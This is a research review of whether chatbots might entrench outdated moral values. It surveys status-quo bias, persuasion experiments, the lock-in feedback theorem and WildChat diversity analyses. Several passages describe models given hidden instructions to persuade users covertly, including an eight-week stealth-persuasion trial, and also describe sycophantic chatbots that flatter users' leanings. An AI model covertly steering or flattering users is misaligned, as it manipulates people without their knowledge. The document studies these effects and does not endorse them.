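The most direct evidence for the first link comes from a Canadian study by Seth Wynes and two colleagues. They put more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy to 11 models, in nearly 55,000 prompts (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026). For the policy part, a controlled experiment, they wrote 24 dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each plan once as new and once as already in force (ScholarPeer, *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo*, 2026). In one pair, a political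 staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

Across six of the models, the advice was to go ahead about 70% of the time when a plan already existed and about 34% of the time when the plan was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

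Favouring the status quo differs from holding outdated values. If a country has just legalised same-sex marriage, a model with outdated values might recommend repeal, while a model with a status quo bias would recommend keeping the new law. The Waterloo researchers changed only which option was in force, so a fixed preference for one option, old-fashioned or not, can't explain the gap between 70% and 34%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) also swaps the labels to rule out such a preference. Newer training text probably wouldn't remove the bias, since the 2026 models still have it.

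The bias can still produce outdated advice when a model's information is old. If that information omits a change in a law, the advice may defend the old version as if it were still in force.

The advice on cars is harder to interpret. The models recommended electric cars more often to users who claimed to live in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people buy them. Training text from before the rise in sales could explain this shortfall, and so could ordinary caution. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) gives a little evidence against the first explanation, because it finds no systematic link between models' environmental answers and their size, origin or release context.

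Models may also be biased toward inaction. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did, and they leaned toward answering "no" however researchers worded the question. The lean toward "no" could explain both answers about the wind turbines. The advice is discouraging for someone proposing a reform whatever the cause, but if the cause is one of these biases, a developer would need to train it away rather than update the model's values.

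### Writing with a model's suggestions

The second link has a longer experimental record. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable model said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable model and 0.19 with the critical one. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and researchers usually call a shift of 0.2 small. The researchers did not run a later survey, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

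Few participants noticed what was happening. Even among those whose own views the model contradicted, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so Jakesch and colleagues added another hidden instruction to return it to its assigned view. Without such an instruction, an ordinary assistant, outdated or not, would probably have gone along with the writer more often.

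*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that a model might influence even careful writers through the choice of ideas it offers. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from those an opinionated assistant offered. If a model's training text lacks a new movement's arguments, a writer could reject every suggestion they dislike and still never see those arguments. The study observed how people wrote and wasn't designed to prove cause and effect.

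In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied writing help from models that had not been told to persuade. Across three studies, 2,939 British writers wrote political paragraphs themselves, then received versions they could edit, which Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had written from their ratings, notes or drafts. In the main study, the writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. The AI versions made the writers' opinions seem more extreme to readers, by 4.5 points out of 100, and made the writers seem more confident, by 7.8 points.

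In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points more than the human-written ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and undetectable where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues measured opinions just before and just after reading, so they did not test whether the changes lasted.

The models strengthened the argument a writer already wanted to make, which matters for value-lock because it helps people campaigning for a new norm as much as those defending the old one. AI assistance could still make public argument more uniform, since readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on most measures. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise finds that AI edits push essays in the same direction whichever model makes them, although essays can become similar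 in style without expressing the same moral views.

People's opinions can also move toward a model's position when they only read its text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search pages on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those who saw none, and the difference was larger when the summary was at the top of the page.

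### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest experiments test models that are trying to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, or to a control group with no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points out of 100 relative to the control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

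Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims and evidence. However, the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. In a 2024 experiment with more than 2,300 Americans, Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris when the chatbot argued for her. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

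These are political opinions, some of them about specific policies or candidates. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and others with one that avoided the moral question. Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed for the cases where the chatbot avoided the moral question.

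However, the design makes persuasion hard to separate from ordinary drift in the ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people give them again, even if nobody has persuaded them. The control cases averaged 5.4, near the middle, so their average would hardly show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out, but the result needs repeating with more people and with the direction of argument chosen at random. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the later ratings didn't differ significantly from the immediate ones.

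### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the persuasive conversation was guaranteed to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to arise naturally. They built a full assistant with web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified assistant. At the end, some people in this second group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

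Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, they equate these effects to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support. The confidence interval for the hidden effect just touches zero.

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing mention is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument. In a typical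 hidden attempt, the sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they paid participants to discuss social media. An assistant that favoured social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than a balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. A slanted assistant can therefore affect opinions for weeks when the conversation is about the subject.

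Contested moral subjects come up even less often than economics. On the same platform, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%. When people bring politics to a model, they mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 89.5% of their political messages as information seeking, writing or document processing.

Outdated norms might reach people more often than these figures suggest, because they can also affect answers outside political conversations, such as which pronoun a model uses for a surgeon or what it tells a parent about discipline. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. People can follow advice without adopting the values behind it, but they may come to accept a norm if they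 repeatedly act on it. An eight-week trial about one policy can't show whether years of small cues would have this effect.

### Resistance, rival voices and changed minds

Users can also resist persuasion. In the eight-week trial, people with the persuasive assistant were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. A short warning before the conversation also helps people resist it, according to Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

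People do not always resist a chatbot's influence, though. The voters in the presidential experiment knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but their opinions still shifted. Warnings also did not make the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edit more or choose their own text more often. And to resist a biased chatbot, people have to notice the bias, which is harder when it consists of attitudes that most people held until recently.

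Most experiments expose people to one source and measure their opinions soon afterwards. In ordinary life, people also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, some of which will disagree with that source. Hearing from people who disagree with a model may not be enough to offset its influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found, in four experiments with 6,923 people, that models were more persuasive than selected, well-paid human experts. If most models favoured an older norm, its critics would be at a disadvantage in text conversations, but the experiments give no evidence that models do favour older norms.

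Persuasion can also speed up moral change. The voter experiments moved people toward either candidate, and a persuasive model with newer values than its users would move them toward those values. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Results are weaker for climate sceptics, whose views changed slightly and inconsistently and tended to drift back, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*.

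Whether a model disagrees with the user seems to matter more than which position it takes. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants who talked to a chatbot that opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot gave a balanced view. The study had only 83 participants, and it had no group without a chatbot, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

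Many assistants agree with the user. *Greener Than Humans?* reports that models' environmental answers shift toward the ideology a user states. A model that does this won't persuade a reformer to return to an older norm, but it also won't challenge someone who still holds one. By reinforcing existing views, it could slow moral change without changing anyone's opinion, and an experiment that looks only for changed opinions would miss this effect.

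### An old snapshot against a new one

None of these experiments tests whether an older snapshot of a released model leaves people with older views than its current successor does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o and found that the one from August 2024 moved opinions by 8.6 points and the one from March 2025 by 11.8. But both versions had instructions about which side to take, so the difference reflects skill in persuasion and not the age of their values. Yakura and colleagues' experiment, in which people talked to Talkie or GPT-5.5, comes closer to this test, but Talkie's training text ends in 1930, and the models people rely on for advice are at most a few years old.

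A direct trial would begin by finding questions on which public opinion has moved and the two snapshots really do give different answers. Without such questions there is nothing to transmit. It would then give people a realistic task, such as writing to a town council about immigration, and assign them at random to one of four groups:

- the older snapshot;
- the current model;
- the current model with instructions to take the older snapshot's positions;
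- no model.

Neither the older model nor the current one would have web search or instructions to persuade, and participants wouldn't know which one they had. The third group, which uses the current model with the older positions, is necessary because a newer model may simply argue better. If people in this group end up with older views, the positions are responsible rather than the quality of the writing. The researchers would ask for opinions before the task, straight afterwards and a month later. They would include some questions on which the two models agree, where the groups shouldn't differ.

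The main difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs a standard error of about *d* ÷ 2.8. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so an earlier trial with *N* people and standard error *s* gives the number required:

*N* × (2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)²

Take the hypothetical 2024 model that favours less immigration in 50% of its answers, and a successor that does so in 30%. They differ in only a fifth of their answers, so as a rough guess, the gap between their users might be a fifth of the effect of a model that always argues one side. Velez and colleagues' three results then imply these sizes for a comparison of two groups:

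| Kind of exposure | Effect of a one-sided model | A fifth of that effect | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments over eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.007 | about 141,000 |
| Set discussion with a slanted assistant | 0.168 | 0.034 | about 28,000 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.072 | about 1,600 |

The middle row is probably the best guide, because its participants had a set subject and the assistant wasn't openly trying to win an argument. A trial of 28,000 people is large but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than twice that number. The trial could be much smaller if it used questions on which the snapshots disagree more. If they differed in two fifths of their answers, about 7,000 people would be enough.

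A longer version of the study could also test whether the effect lasts after people stop using the older snapshot. Halfway through, the researchers would move some of its users to the current model, as happens when a company retires a model. If those users' opinions soon matched those of people who had used the current model throughout, replacing old snapshots would undo most of the harm.

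## The feedback loop between users and retrained models

Replacing an old snapshot doesn't end its influence if the new model has learned from people the old one influenced. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations with users who haven't opted out. A user who picks up an attitude from ChatGPT and repeats it in a later conversation may therefore help teach that attitude to the next version.

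Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop will eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. They support the hypothesis with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real chatbot conversations. The theorem is the clearest of the three but the furthest from moral questions.

### How people and an AI count the same evidence twice

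The mathematical model has *N* agents (one AI and *N* − 1 people), who all estimate an unknown number μ. At each step, every agent takes a measurement of μ, with some random error. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements so far, and its private confidence grows in proportion to the number of measurements it has taken.

Each agent also has a combined belief, which includes what it hears from others. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from all of them. For each person,

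combined confidence = private confidence + λ₂ × the AI's combined confidence

The person's combined estimate is an average of their private estimate and the AI's, weighted by the two terms on the right. The AI combines people's reports in the same way, giving each a weight of λ₁. If λ₁ is 1, the AI accepts a report's stated confidence. If it is 0.1, the AI treats the report as a tenth as reliable as stated, and if it is 0, the AI ignores the report.

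The trouble is that nobody keeps track of where the confidence came from. Suppose one person's first measurement is too high. The AI absorbs a fraction λ₁ of it and passes the result to everyone, and each person absorbs a fraction λ₂ of that. The first person then hears their own measurement back and takes it for independent confirmation. Added up over all the people, one round trip multiplies the weight of the original measurement by

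(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the early error has less effect with each pass through the feedback loop, and new measurements eventually correct it. If the product is above 1, the effect grows with each pass.

Qiu and colleagues give the example of one AI with 100 users (*N* = 101). If each side gives the other's reports a tenth of their full weight, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The table keeps λ₁ at 0.1 and varies only the users' trust in the AI.

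| Users' trust in the AI (λ₂) | Multiplier per round trip | Weight of one early measurement after 10 round trips | After 50 round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times at each of these multipliers. At 0.9, the combined estimates approached the true number. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong number. Confidence grew exponentially while real evidence arrived at a steady rate, so new measurements soon had almost no effect on the estimates.

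The theorem must contain a notation error. As printed, it states that above the threshold, the private estimate never reaches the truth. But the private estimate is a plain average of independent measurements, so it approaches the truth however much the agents trust one another. The proof in the appendix is about the combined estimate, and the result makes sense only for that estimate.

The result also shows only that the combined estimate has zero probability of ending up exactly at μ, not how large the error is. When 100 people make independent errors, the errors largely cancel, so the group could lock in a number very close to the right one. The danger is greater if everyone starts with the same prejudice, but the model excludes that case by assuming independent errors.

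If the AI adds up its users' confidence, the threshold gets easier to cross as the number of users grows. With a million users, weights of 0.001 on each side would be enough. If the AI averages its users' reports instead, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out, and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1. The loop would then run away only if people gave the AI's reports more weight than their face value. Qiu and colleagues accept that the condition doesn't hold automatically for very large groups, since people tend to trust each member less as a group grows.

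A bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to values is that it requires a true answer. Nobody can measure whether a country should admit fewer immigrants the way agents measure μ. Qiu and colleagues suggest that without an objective truth, a population may converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The true answer also never changes in the model. If it did, even a person without AI would be slow to notice, because their private estimate gives the oldest measurement as much weight as the newest. Above the threshold, the group's beliefs would hardly change.

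### Freezing a model and updating it

A frozen snapshot learns nothing from its users, so λ₁ is 0. The multiplier is therefore also 0, no matter how many people use the snapshot or how much they trust it, so this feedback loop does not occur.

A fixed bias can still mislead people. Suppose a snapshot from 2024 keeps telling a user that 55% of Americans want less immigration, when the figure is now 29%. The user also sees a new, accurate poll every month, and treats each answer from the snapshot as fresh evidence worth a quarter of a poll. In the long run the user will estimate

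(29 + 0.25 × 55) ÷ 1.25 ≈ 34%

The user's estimate stays about 5 points too high as long as they keep consulting the snapshot. But the error stops growing, and further polls will gradually reduce it once they stop.

Training on users' conversations would let the AI learn about the new polls from people who have read them, but it would also raise λ₁ above zero and start the feedback loop. An update can therefore make a model less outdated while also contributing to lock-in. The severity of this conflict depends on where the new training data comes from. Views that people formed without the model's help add new information without feeding the model's own views back to it, but they are getting harder to find because models now write part of the web.

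Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study the speed of updating directly. In their model, each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of the people they know. An AI feeds its own summary into these averages and updates it by the rule

new output = ρ × previous output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current opinions

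A ρ close to 1 means slow updating. The society consists of a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves, so the majority's evidence counts for too much even without an AI. The weights in the last term are the shares of the AI's training data that come from each group. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any single choice of weights would bring the final consensus closer to the average of everyone's original evidence, for every plausible degree of segregation and of reliance on the AI. They find that a range of weights works if updating is slow enough, but practically none works once updating is faster than a certain threshold, because the AI copies opinions that social influence has already distorted and feeds them back.

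The theorem identifies a real drawback of updating quickly, but it can't show how quickly a developer should update when public values are changing. The result depends on the assumptions that the truth stays the same and that nobody receives any evidence after the first step. Under these assumptions, a slow AI does well because it holds on to what people thought before they influenced one another, and those opinions never go out of date. Where norms are changing, the same slowness makes a language model's values outdated.

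The weight each group gets in training also matters. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, an AI that takes more than 80% of its training weight from the majority always does worse than no AI, at least when both groups rely on it equally. Favouring the minority isn't a reliable remedy, because when people rely only a little on the AI, this helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

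A simulation of writing style suggests a similar drawback to updating models. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with the help of a shared language model. Their styles became more alike at first under every arrangement tested. When the model also learned repeatedly from the authors' output, their styles converged faster and ended up more alike. Freezing a model may therefore slow the loss of variety without preventing it. However, the simulation covers features of language, not opinions.

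### A hundred simulated people and one authority

To see how the loop might work with opinions expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an "authority". The people's starting opinions came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The opinions covered four topics: whether public discussion has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for young people, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

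In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and announced its own. Each simulated person then revised their opinion, with an assigned level of trust such as "moderately high". Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, each of the four groups had clustered at around 0.1 or 0.9. The group discussing Ginsburg began divided, with an average near 0.5, and finished at about 0.9.

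The instructions probably produced much of this result. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, which ruled out a compromise or a summary of the disagreement. The simulated people had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, and could not call the issue complex. A group that follows such rules will tend to lose its middle positions whether or not there is a feedback loop. One model also played every part, so any leaning it had on a topic would pull all 100 people the same way. Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include new evidence, which would test whether a group can still change its mind.

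An earlier version of the simulation shows how much the set-up can matter. Simulated users questioned a tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of 100 statements. The tutor drew its answers from the same list. In two of three runs, the list came to cover a single topic, which was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. But the list had a fixed length, so every new entry pushed out an old one. When Qiu and colleagues removed the limit, the lock-in disappeared. They dropped the design and reported the failure in an appendix.

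### Real conversations before and after a new version

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier as training material. Their edition contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website in exchange for sharing what they wrote. If the loop is narrowing people's ideas, their messages should become less varied over time, and the decline should speed up when a new model version trained on data from more recent users is released.

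The researchers used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. Their main analysis keeps only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure how different two concepts are, it finds the smallest branch that contains both. "Abortion" and "euthanasia" might share a small branch about medical ethics, while "abortion" and "volcano" might meet only at the trunk. *Lineage diversity* summarises this over many random pairs of concepts:

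diversity = 1 − log(average of [tree size ÷ shared branch size]) ÷ log(tree size)

The score is 1 if every pair meets only at the trunk and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts where every pair shares a branch of 100 concepts, it is 1 − log 100 ÷ log 10,000, or 0.5.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 99 pairs in 100 from the same tree are completely unrelated but the last pair is the same concept twice, the average inside the first logarithm is about 101, and the score again falls to about 0.5. A few people who send the same request over and over could make the whole user base look much less varied. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as many others, but less obvious repetition would have stayed in.

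They then used a *regression kink design*. This method fits separate curves to the diversity scores before and after the website switched to a new version, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly at the switch. The seasons, the news and the mix of users usually change gradually, so they should change the slope gradually too. An abrupt change on the day of the switch suggests that the new version caused it.

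On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downward at all three switches in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. At the first GPT-3.5 switch, the result was the same on all six measures that the researchers tried. At the second, the change was statistically significant on only two of the six, and on one of the others the trend turned upward.

The evidence for a general decline in diversity is mixed. Over the whole period, the moral and political concepts in users' messages became less varied for GPT-4 but more varied for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, allowing for date, language and other differences. All six estimates linked new model versions to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07).

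### Whether the new versions had learned from users

The hypothesis requires each new version to have learned from people whom an earlier version influenced. The updated versions of GPT-3.5 can't have done so through their pretraining text, which ends in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* gives that cutoff for the first version in the study, OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* for the June 2023 version, and OpenRouter's *GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k* for the January 2024 version. Either update may have included newer human feedback in post-training, but the study has no evidence about that.

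OpenAI probably didn't train the new versions on conversations from WildChat's own users, because the website accessed the models through OpenAI's API. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer agrees. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

WildChat's users apparently don't resemble typical chatbot users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later edition of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat had far more programming and creative writing, and even its occasional users behaved like Copilot's most active ones. It also contained a lot of automated traffic, in which one template recurs with small changes. Most of this traffic came after the period Qiu and colleagues studied, but the lineage diversity measure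 would count such repetition as a loss of ideas.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that Copilot's users changed much more as a group than individually, because later arrivals had different habits from earlier ones. If a new GPT version attracted different users to the WildChat site, the trend in overall diversity could change sharply even though nobody's interests had narrowed. Following individual users guards against mistaking one change for the other, but that part of the analysis has the weakest results.

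A new version can also change what people write without a feedback loop, in which their writing would change the model in return. If the new version is better at programming or gives shorter answers, people may bring it different tasks from the first day. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped.

Other records of chatbot use don't show a consistent narrowing. Copilot's users covered 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of their time in the data, while WildChat's less active users covered more. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had obtained them under European data protection law. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the variety of topics per person rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 on a standard index, and it rose markedly after the release of GPT-4o. In this case diversity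 increased after a new model's release rather than falling, though GPT-4o could also handle speech and images, which may have given people more uses for it.

None of these studies measures how much people's values vary. Lineage diversity would be low if a thousand users all asked about abortion, even if their views on it differed widely. It would be high if they asked about a thousand subjects but judged them all in the same way, and only this second case would look like lock-in. Researchers could test for lock-in better by asking users the same moral questions before and after a new model version is released and measuring how widely their answers vary.

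### Experiments with people

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested half of the loop, how an AI influences its users. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision.

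The chatbot raised many more arguments for the side a person leaned toward than against it. Even so, people who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. The effect was about as strong for moral decisions as for others. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the two sides would move apart.

People who consult the same AI do seem to converge, as the lock-in hypothesis assumes. But on questions with a correct answer, the advice also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot gave participants facts they didn't have, whereas the AI in the theorem goes wrong because it repeats people's own errors back to them. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect a chatbot to flatter them and largely allow for it. If so, people don't always mistake a repetition of their own views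 for independent confirmation, and the theorem's assumptions about them are too pessimistic. But when the researchers made the chatbot more flattering than usual, the two sides ended up about as far apart as they would have been without it.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports a different result for brainstorming. People thought up new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some of them written by an AI. The AI examples made the group's ideas more varied, but no more creative on average. The effect on moral opinions might be different, because an unusual use for an object doesn't challenge anyone's convictions.

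Neither experiment trained a new model on what its participants had said, so the second half of the loop remains untested in people. A developer could test it by training two versions that differ only in whether their training data includes recent user conversations, and randomly assigning users to them. Random assignment would also separate the effect of a new version from the effects of other changes that month. Outside researchers have fewer options, but Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random half of its users.

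### Ways to weaken the loop

The most direct safeguard is for the developer to discount feedback that the model has influenced. In the theorem's equations, this removes the loop completely, because the AI has access to what it last told people and how much weight they gave it, and can subtract that part from their reports. If a user reports 12 units of confidence and 2 of them came from the AI, it counts only 10. Unlike a frozen snapshot, the AI can still learn from what its users discover for themselves.

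Partial discounting, which removes a fraction *f* of the AI's own influence, reduces the multiplier to (1 − *f*) times its former value. If the multiplier is 1.1, removing a tenth of that influence is enough to bring the multiplier below 1. If the AI and each of 100 users give each other a weight of 0.2, the multiplier is 4, and the developer would have to remove more than three quarters of the AI's influence to bring it below 1.

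In practice, nobody can tell what share of a person's opinion came from a chatbot. A developer who tries to correct for this influence will leave some of the feedback in place if they underestimate it, or discard changes of opinion that the chatbot didn't cause if they overestimate it. Some people may also be glad that a chatbot's good argument led them to give up a prejudice, and a rule that discounts all such changes would keep the next model closer to that prejudice.

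*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows more generally that training methods which treat people's preferences as fixed can reward an AI for changing those preferences in ways people may not want. It also compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. All eight either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be of much use, so there may be no simple formula for deciding which influenced preferences should count.

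Developers could avoid some of the difficulty by collecting opinions before the model can affect them. Raters could answer a moral question before seeing the model's answer, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated their leaning before the chat. This would remove the effect of that conversation, but not of earlier ones. Surveys of people who seldom use chatbots would go further, because λ₂ is close to zero for them. These surveys would supply current opinions that the model has barely influenced, which neither a frozen model nor one trained on its own users can do. But ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, so people who seldom use chatbots are a shrinking and probably unusual group, and they still talk to friends who use them.

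Using several models instead of one might also help. Acemoglu and colleagues show that separate AI systems, each trained on the group with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improve learning on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Using separate systems requires knowing which group is well informed about each topic. That is feasible for local health services or a regional job market, but harder for abortion, because people who disagree about it also disagree about whose experience should count.

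Personalisation applies the same idea to individuals. In the simulation of writing style, the final diversity of the writers' language tripled, from 0.057 to 0.171, as the AI's updates shifted from the whole group to each writer's own work. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation merely divides one large echo chamber into many small ones. Under their own threshold, though, a runaway loop is harder to start in a small chamber. With one user and one AI, the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one side has to trust the other beyond face value. However, a personal assistant learns only from its user, so λ₁ may be high. Personalisation could preserve the variety of opinion in a society while making each person less likely to change their mind.
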